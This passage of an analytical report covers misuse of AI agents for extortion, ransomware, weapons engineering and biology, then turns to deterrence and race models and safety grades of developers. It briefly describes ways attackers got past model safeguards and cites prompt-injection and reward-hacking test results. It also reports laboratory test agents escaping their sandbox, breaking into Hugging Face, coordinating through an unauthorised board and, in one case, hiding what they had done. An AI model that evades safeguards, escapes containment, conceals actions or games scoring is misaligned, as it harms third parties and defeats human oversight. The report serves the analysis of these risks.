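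A second case is harder to classify. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations and ran agents around the clock to search security products for unknown flaws. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of the material the group collected matched the interests of a state, but Anthropic names no agency behind it.

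State-backed groups also use hosted models to build systems that can then run without them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a consultant in Bamako used Claude to write a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic believes he worked with the country's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

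Producing more content has not always brought influence operations a larger audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic found drew almost no reaction. The operations that reached large audiences used state media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that already had listeners.

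### Extortion and ransomware

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also copy the data and threaten to publish it, and some skip the encryption.

The first well-known cases involving agents date from 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes two cases that relied on Anthropic's hosted models. In one, Claude Code was used to run a large extortion operation, and in the other, a criminal with only basic coding skills sold AI-generated ransomware. In the same month as that report, the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware built on an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (ITPro, *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first 'AI-powered' ransomware*). The program, PromptLock, shows that a small open model can write parts of an attack during the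 attack, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, and no gang had used it.

The best evidence of how criminals work with agents comes from the ransomware gang Aur0ra, because investigators obtained some of its files. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) summarises what the security company Sophos found in files from Cursor, a commercial programming tool. The gang gave its agents access to companies' networks and told them what to look for. The agents mapped the networks, searched for passwords and in some cases gained administrative control. Three of the companies where this happened later appeared on the gang's website for stolen data. People still carried out the initial break-ins and deployed the ransomware.

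The operators told the models that they were running authorised security tests. At first the operators used Anthropic's models almost exclusively, and they later added Cursor's own Composer model and models from xAI and Moonshot AI. The gang seems to have used even Moonshot's open-weight models as a hosted service through Cursor, so it did not get the privacy of running a model on its own machines.

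The security firm Gambit examined a server that the Aur0ra gang had left exposed and found that the gang had run Claude Sonnet against ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026. The agent did not always achieve its goals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. OODA Loop reports that Reuters confirmed the gang had breached at least seven companies. In one of the instructions that Sophos recovered, an operator told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something quieter, so the operator was evidently watching the agent and had enough experience to correct it.

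In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes an attack from late June 2026 with much less supervision. His company, Sysdig, calls it the first documented case of agentic ransomware, in which an AI agent runs the extortion from start to finish. The agent entered through an exposed server and moved to another of the victim's systems, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. It issued more than 600 separate sets of commands. When one login failed, it diagnosed the fault and was running a correction 31 seconds later.

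"From start to finish" overstates what the agent did on its own. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says a person chose the victim, set up the servers and pointed the agent at its target. The agent also started with a working database password, which somebody had probably stolen earlier.

The agent also handled the extortion badly. It never saved the encryption key, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developers' documentation. The agent may have copied it from memory, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address also belongs to an active wallet, which the attacker may control. Sysdig could not see how the attacker had configured the agent, and Brandefense points out that no government agency has confirmed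 the case.

In September 2026, a member of the 3AM ransomware group attacked schools in the United Kingdom. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* reports that the security firm Bitdefender inferred that the attacker used an AI agent, because they rewrote failed commands faster than a person could type them and made mistakes typical of a model working from memory. Bitdefender thinks a person set the goals and the agent did the repetitive work, but does not know which model the attacker used.

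The largest thefts on record come from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes how they used Claude to take more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and to enter an airline's systems holding data on tens of millions of passengers. Another affiliate collected over 2,100 access tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

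These criminals also stole API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a hosted model. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name. One affiliate used a single stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. According to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, stolen access sells for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language markets. The lowest of these prices are below the list price of an open-weight model such as GLM 5.3, so a criminal may have little financial reason to switch to one.

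Some attackers also hijack open-weight models that other people are running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent that searches poorly protected servers for AI models and runs on any it finds, including a company's own copy of a model or its access to a commercial one. The agent's instructions allow up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec caught it with a decoy server that did not execute the attacker's tools, so the case shows what the agent's makers intended but not what it achieved.

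| Case | Period | Model | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code | 2025 | Claude, hosted | Anthropic |
| Aur0ra | From April 2026 | Several, hosted, through Cursor | Sophos, Gambit and CloudSEK |
| JadePuffer | June 2026 | Unknown, possibly several | Sysdig |
| 3AM attack on UK schools | September 2026 | Unknown | Bitdefender |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude, hosted, partly on stolen keys | Anthropic |
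| Agent caught by decoy | Summer 2026 | Hijacked models, hosted or self-hosted | Symantec |

No gang in these cases is known to have run an open-weight model on its own hardware. But two of the attackers used models that have not been identified, and a gang running its own model would be harder to catch.

A person working alone can now do a great deal of damage. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude, entirely through stolen API keys, to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14. The activist combined the stolen data with earlier leaks in a dark-web search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state or an individual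 is behind it.

Still, the methods were mostly old. Sophos (2026) argues that AI is changing the speed of intrusions more than their fundamentals. It describes an operator whose agents took days to develop more than 70 ways of evading detection, work that would have taken weeks with manual testing. The operator later used the results to deploy ransomware. Attackers still have to get in and move the stolen data out, and defenders can watch for both.

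### Drones and weapons

Three kinds of drone are easy to confuse. The first is remotely piloted, and a person watches the camera picture and steers until the end of the attack. The second can follow a target that a person has selected, so it can complete an attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. The third finds and selects its own target, and treaty talks on autonomous weapons are mainly about this kind.

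According to Anthropic's 2026 report, a small Russian team began using Claude Code in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of autonomous explosive drones. A small language model on board would choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. The team trained its recognition software on footage of combat in Ukraine and classified what appeared in it as "enemy" or "friendly".

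The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flights or attacks. It judges that the members were freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state body or armed group. They claimed that Russia's Ministry of Defence funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. If their claim is true, a state paid for the work but kept it outside its own institutions.

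Anthropic also found a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The cell used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. One wrote guidance code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell got others through by hiding their purpose and spreading the work over many sessions.

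The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. There is no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

In Yemen, the AI agent helped engineer a rocket but was not part of it. The rocket homes in on its target in the last seconds of flight using technology much older than language models, and a person still decides what to fire it at. The case is evidence that agents can replace some of the engineers an armed group cannot hire. Neither this case nor the Russian project shows an armed group using a drone that selects its own targets in combat.

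### Biology

Governments worry that AI could help people with no training to make a biological weapon. Language models score higher than experts on some tests of laboratory knowledge, but a person who knows the right answer may still fail to carry out the lab work. To measure the practical effect, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models while the others had only the internet. Independent adjudicators assessed the results, and the team registered its statistical analysis plan before learning who had been in which group.

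Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is four people and five. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but nine successes are too few to rule out a considerable effect. At the 95% confidence level, the results are compatible with anything from AI reducing the completion rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

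The participants used models from mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable public trial with newer ones. Anthropic writes in its 2026 report that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models. The trial's result for novices therefore may not hold for an expert using a 2026 model.

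The people in the five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed were all working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. In one case, a platform helped dozens of researchers use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the research, planned for a military institute, aimed to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon, according to The Next Web.

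When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model from another company. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days. In another case, safeguards limited a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the models' contribution to be mainly clerical.

### When the laboratories' own agents broke in

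Some of the most autonomous attacks of 2026 came from the leading laboratories. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws. SlashGear writes that the agents were looking for the answers to the exercises and that one tried to hide what it had done.

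METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted its own investigation and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

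In these cases, the agents attacked a real organisation that nobody had chosen as a target while doing a legitimate task, whereas Aur0ra and the GTG-1002 operators selected their targets and supervised at least the main steps. The laboratories' agents were also better equipped, because a company testing a new model has it before any customer does and can run more than a thousand copies at once. In the cases Anthropic published in 2026, the only misuse it found of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was one attempt at distillation.

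The break-ins by laboratories' agents show that an agent can cause a serious incident without a malicious builder. An outside builder with a careless test setup and a strong enough model could cause the same kind of accident. The break-ins do not show that laboratories are more dangerous than criminals. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them, while the ShinyHunters affiliates put stolen records on a public website to force a victim to pay. A laboratory can also repair its test environment, and it has a reputation and a business to lose.

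The two records also can't be compared by counting incidents, because laboratories publish their failures and criminals do not. The laboratories' disclosures are not entirely voluntary, however. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight.

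### How much of the record is missing

Estimates of how often criminals use AI vary widely. Sophos reviewed the cases its monitoring service handled in the year to June 2026 and confirmed AI-related malicious activity in 34. That is probably under 2% of the total, since its analysts investigate thousands of incidents a year. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security firm Semperis, in which 84% of ransomware victims reported that attackers had used AI.

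Neither number is a good estimate of how often agents carry out attacks. Victims usually can't see what software the attacker was running, and someone who received an unusually fluent scam email may reasonably answer yes to a question about AI. Semperis also sells protection against ransomware. Sophos counted only what its analysts could confirm, and an agent running on the attacker's machine may leave no recognisable trace in the victim's network. The true share of attacks with substantial AI involvement is probably above 2%, but the survey gives no reason to think it is near 84%.

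The number of previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploit is also rising. SlashGear, citing Google, reports more than 20 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. Google has found attackers using agents to look for such flaws, but the count does not show how many of the August flaws were found by agents, or whether defenders have simply become better at noticing them.

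Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its investigators could read what many of the users had asked for. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on rented chips leaves no such record with its developer, Z.ai. The known cases therefore overrepresent hosted models, and Claude in particular, and their number depends partly on how hard Anthropic looks for misuse.

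Some of Anthropic's cases also involve other models. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to write software for attacking air defences, with Taiwan as the test scenario. The researcher also ran another model on an internal network, and Anthropic could not see what that model did. The Aur0ra files, however, came from the gang rather than from a laboratory's monitoring, and they show criminals choosing hosted models even after those models no longer complied readily.

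That preference may already be changing. Anthropic's published cases end in August 2026, the month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If criminals have since switched to it, Anthropic can no longer see their activity, and it could end up banning fewer accounts while attacks increase.

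## Do less accountable actors face different incentives?

A gang that switches from Claude to a downloaded model no longer risks losing its account. Many people who worry about outside builders generalise from cases like this one, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Liability, reputation, customers and regulators restrain large developers.
2. These pressures restrain other builders less, and some of those builders want to do harm.
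3. Capable AI systems reach these builders anyway.
4. The least careful builders therefore set the level of risk for everyone, however careful the large developers are.

The first three statements are factual claims, and whether they are true depends on the kind of builder. The conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that someone with a slightly older model can do about as much damage as someone with the newest.

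### What restrains large developers

Large AI companies have money and reputations to protect. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, reports that wrongful-death claims over large AI companies' chatbots have multiplied. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) also cites a Florida lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's product is defective, an investigation of the company by 42 attorneys general, and European fines of up to 7% of turnover. Plaintiffs and regulators could recover very little from a student who published a dangerous scaffold.

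Reputation restrains developers less, because outsiders can hardly tell which of them are careful. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, points out that public leaderboards rank a new model on performance and price within hours of its release. Developers test safety in private, against standards they set themselves, and do not have to publish the results. Customers can therefore reward the more capable model much more easily than the safer one. Some customers also want fewer restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

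Exposure to lawsuits does not guarantee that a developer will be careful, either. Elon Musk's xAI can be sued in the same courts as Anthropic, but the institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

### What deters everyone else

A threat of punishment deters people if they expect to lose more than they gain. This happens when q × L is greater than G, where q is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss equivalent to the penalty and G is the gain from the attack. Governments can also deter by denial, which means reducing the expected gain by making the attack likely to fail. How well each method works depends heavily on the builder.

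A ransomware gang wants money, and harming people is its way of getting it. Police can rarely make arrests across borders, so q, the chance of arrest, is small. Suppose a gang expects to earn $1 million from an attack. To deter it, the penalty has to feel worse than losing $100 million if the chance of arrest is 1%, but only $5 million if the chance is 20%. Catching more criminals would therefore deter them even if sentences stayed the same. Gangs also have business reasons to keep their agents under control. Victims have no reason to pay someone who cannot restore their files, as in the JadePuffer case.

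Armed groups differ in how much they have to lose. One that governs territory has barracks, fighters and perhaps a foreign sponsor, and its enemies can threaten all of these. A small cell that wants to kill as many people as possible and expects to die has nothing comparable to lose, so it can be stopped only by denying it the means to attack. An AI agent can do some of an engineer's work, as one did for the missile builders in Yemen, but an armed group still needs materials and test flights.

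Hobbyists rarely want to hurt anyone, and the law can easily deter those who do, because most of them can be found and have jobs to lose. But punishment cannot deter an accident that nobody foresees. A hobbyist's safety depends largely on the model's default behavior, which varies widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the start-up Gray Swan of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Within 15 attacks, testers took over Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A hobbyist who chooses Nemotron for privacy takes a much larger risk without being reckless.

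Foreign companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have customers, investors and a home regulator, so they resemble OpenAI more than they resemble a criminal gang. Other governments can threaten their sales or their supply of chips. Liability restrains these companies less. If someone attacked a British school with a modified copy of GLM-5.3, the school would struggle to sue Z.ai, and the company would lose little from the attack. A foreign victim of an attack that used an American company's published weights would face much the same difficulty.

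States have the most to lose but face the least legal risk. Retaliation can deter them only if the victim can tell who attacked, and Anthropic argues that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals this. Governments also tolerate a good deal of spying from one another, so an intelligence service that steals documents expects little punishment. Deterrence probably works better against an attack on a power grid, which could start a war.

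All of these builders can obtain capable systems, though a hobbyist who runs a model at home may wait up to a year for an ability that the leading laboratories already have. The most worrying builders have the means to do great harm and nothing that anyone can threaten. Such builders have been rare, because an organisation large enough to do great harm usually has a lot to lose. Cheap agents could make them more common by doing some of the work that a small group cannot hire people to do.

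The idea that the least careful builders set the level of risk is most plausible when older models can cause the harm and a single successful attack does lasting damage. Criminals can attack a neglected hospital network with an older model, for example. But accidents that only the newest models could cause will happen first at the leading laboratories, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests.

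### One actor among many

For harms of that kind, the number of builders matters. Suppose each of n builders independently takes a harmful step with probability p. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one takes the step is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, this is 4.9% for 5 builders and 63% for 100. To keep it below 5% with 100 builders, each one's chance would have to be about one in 2,000.

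The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the same formula for people who all mean well in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a scientific discovery. Each actor estimates the step's value to the common good and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimate is the true value V plus a random error. If V is negative, p is the probability that the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. This equals 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is smaller than x.

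Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. Then each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates tends to be well above the truth. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

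The decision to publish a model's weights fits this description well. One developer can publish even if all the others object, nobody can take the weights back, and the developer may sincerely believe that publication does more good than harm. The description does not fit ransomware gangs, because whether they attack depends on motive and opportunity. The formula still gives the chance that at least one gang attacks, but a better estimate of the common good will not lower p.

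The result also depends heavily on whether the builders decide independently. If 100 builders each have a 1% chance of acting, but rely on the same information and always decide alike, the chance that anyone acts is only 1%, though if one acts, all 100 do. If they form ten independent groups that each decide as one, the chance is 9.6%. The chance that someone acts can also be higher than the formula gives. If exactly one of the 100 always acts, perhaps because a single criminal toolmaker can supply the whole market, and each is equally likely to be the one, each builder's chance is still 1%, but someone is certain to act. The average number of builders who act is one in every case.

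Real builders tend to copy one another and often start from the same few models, so their mistakes are probably related. That makes an incident somewhat less likely than the formula implies, but a cluster of incidents more likely. If a flaw in a popular scaffold leads agents to delete files, thousands of owners may discover it in the same week.

Builders also differ in p. Five careful builders with a 1% chance each have a combined chance of 4.9%, and adding one builder with a 50% chance raises it to 52%. Making the first five perfectly safe would then reduce the total by only about two percentage points. Where most of the danger comes from a few known groups, locating them would reduce the risk far more than rules that apply equally to everyone.

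Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning actors should hold back more than their own judgment suggests. They could share information, defer to a vote or follow an existing law. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year agreed on guidelines. An actor can also correct for the problem alone, by asking how good the step would look if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, actors should go ahead only if their estimate of the step's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two of them, or 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw inherent in all actors.

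Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that following national law only partly solves the problem. If every developer obeys its own government, the country with the most favourable view of publication will allow it, and the same problem arises between nations.

Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who defied general opinion in the past often did a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this may be so. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independent action helped. For open weights, the dispute depends on whether publishing a given model does more good than harm, which may be true of a translation model but not of one that writes exploits. When it is true, it helps to have many developers who can publish the model, because one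 overcautious company cannot stop it.

### Why competition can reduce caution

Competition can also make careful developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

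The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the reduction only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with μ, because reducing safety improves a team's chance of winning less when skill matters more.

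Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own skill | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's skill | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Teams are less cautious when they know their own or each other's skill, for two reasons. A team that knows it is weak would seldom win by being careful, so it loses little by taking risks. When teams know everyone's skill, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Less enmity lowers the risk considerably. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five teams that lack this knowledge drops from 60% to 20%.

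There are exceptions. More competitors can make the race safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. At low levels of skill and enmity, the race can also be safer when teams know one another's skill than when each knows only its own.

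The model leaves out much of what happens in 2026. It has a single prize and no regulators or customers, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real laboratories release comparable systems within months of one another, and any of those systems can do damage. The model doesn't apply to a ransomware gang, which isn't trying to build the first powerful AI. It does fit the leading laboratories, their Chinese competitors and the governments behind them. They follow one another's benchmark scores closely, which puts them nearer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

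When every team knows the others' skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level also falls to 0.2. How far outside builders lag in capability therefore matters even if they never misuse a model, because a company that sees open-weight models catching up can take fewer precautions without losing its lead.

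### One argument for opposite policies

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Donald Trump argues against regulation by claiming that stricter rules could let China overtake the United States. He has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". The reasoning is that if the less careful side will build the technology anyway, restraint only affects who builds it first.

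Others conclude that careful countries should keep AI technology from careless actors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development for safety reasons and also wrote that the US should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips. The Trump administration restricted access in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models.

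The two policies are compatible but rest on different assumptions. Trump's case against regulation depends on the assumptions that rules would slow American companies enough for them to lose the lead, and that the lead protects people. The case for denial depends on the assumption that controls can delay other builders long enough to justify the drawbacks.

Graylin and Rosenwasser reject both positions. In response to the first, they point out that China already regulates AI at home. Public AI services there must pass a security assessment before they launch, and more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. They also note that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chip, although it was better than the available domestic chips. They argue that a country in an all-out race would have bought it. But Beijing may still be racing if it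 is accepting a delay now in order to depend less on American suppliers later.

The filings refute the claim that Chinese companies operate without rules. They are weaker evidence that those rules address the risks that worry other governments, because an assessment before a service opens in China does not control what a foreign user does with downloaded weights.

Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose denying chips to China, arguing that three years of controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

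Fear of a rival can also create a race. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News. In the race model, holding a competitor back increases the leader's lead, which makes the leader more careful, but it may also increase enmity, which makes the leader less careful. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured enmity between the two countries on such a scale.

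The leading laboratories have meanwhile relaxed their own rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its caution now depends on its lead, much as in the race model.

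The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own, and some of the companies tied their promises to what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with a lasting one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. A dropped promise doesn't prove that, since a company can still decide to hold a model back.

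A company that pauses alone may well lose ground to less careful competitors, so Anthropic's change is understandable. But it weakens the argument about less careful builders, which assumes that the restraints on large developers hold regardless of what others do. If Anthropic loosens its rules because others are catching up, some of the resulting risk comes from Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but neither offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted companies in several countries, including the US and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

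### How Chinese and American developers compare

People who talk about less careful builders often mean Chinese companies. The institute's index is one of the few attempts to compare them with American companies. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies in six areas. Grades for three of these areas appear below, along with the overall grade, out of a maximum of 4.3.

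| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
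| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American-owned companies scored an average of 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the best and worst American companies are 2.01 points apart, about twice the gap between the two averages. Z.ai and Alibaba scored above xAI overall and above Meta on current harms, an area that includes standard safety tests and user privacy. A government that trusted every American developer and distrusted every Chinese one would misjudge several.

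The grades also partly measure openness, because the reviewers relied mainly on public documents and could not check most of what companies claimed. A company that does careful work in private therefore scores badly. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. None of the three had published a full safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Domestic rules partly compensate for this. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised several practices that Chinese law or official standards prescribe, including content labels and incident reports. The 2026 index does not cover Moonshot AI, and its evidence predates GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

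A safety framework can also reassure readers more than it should. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer rates its own new model, Beam, as having a "Limited" effect in four areas, including biological weapons and hacking. For biology, it compares Beam with twelve open models from American and Chinese companies. Such a comparison can show how much a new model adds to what people can already download, but not whether the models already available are safe. Each release also raises the baseline against which developers can judge the next one.

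Tests of model behaviour give more direct evidence. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports late-2025 results from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China and monitors models from 15 developers worldwide. On its safeguard tests, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60, and only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout. The gap may have narrowed since then. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models Concordia monitors, while safety against loss of human control had stalled.

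The evidence on recent Chinese models is less encouraging. Forkast quotes UK AISI and CAISI as saying that Kimi K3 helped them develop exploits "without pushback". Simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards bypassed those of GLM-5.3. Among these testers, only Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, compared Chinese safeguards with American ones.

Chinese models do refuse more often in some areas. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help spread political falsehoods, and models from Chinese developers complied less often than most Western ones. To find out why, the testers added 50 accurate claims that criticise the Chinese government, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A model that objects only to falsehoods should help with these. The testers concluded that political censorship explained part of the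 two Chinese laboratories' low compliance. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, helped with 83% of the claims critical of China and only 70% of harmless political ones. A high refusal rate can therefore reflect a government's priorities more than concern about harm.

Gray Swan's tests from December 2026 suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how its agents behave. One test measured reward hacking, where an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to iAfrica. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were those from Nvidia, an American company. Two hosted American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 50.9% and 62.8%. Google also made the models that best resisted prompt injection, so even one company's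 products can differ widely.

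## Which laws apply to a small or independent developer?

Most laws for developers of general AI models apply only above a threshold of training compute, revenue or both. A small team that adapts an open-weight model usually falls far below the threshold, so the main AI laws in the EU and the US states require little or nothing of it. China's rules have no such threshold, but their main duties apply only to services offered to the public. Criminal law, sanctions and liability rules apply to everyone.

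Suppose five people download an open-weight model with 49 billion active parameters, fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens of worked examples, add a scaffold and publish the agent. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning takes 6 × 49 billion × 10 billion, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If each rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the fine-tuning would take about 2,000 chip-hours and cost $3,000 to $6,000 at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

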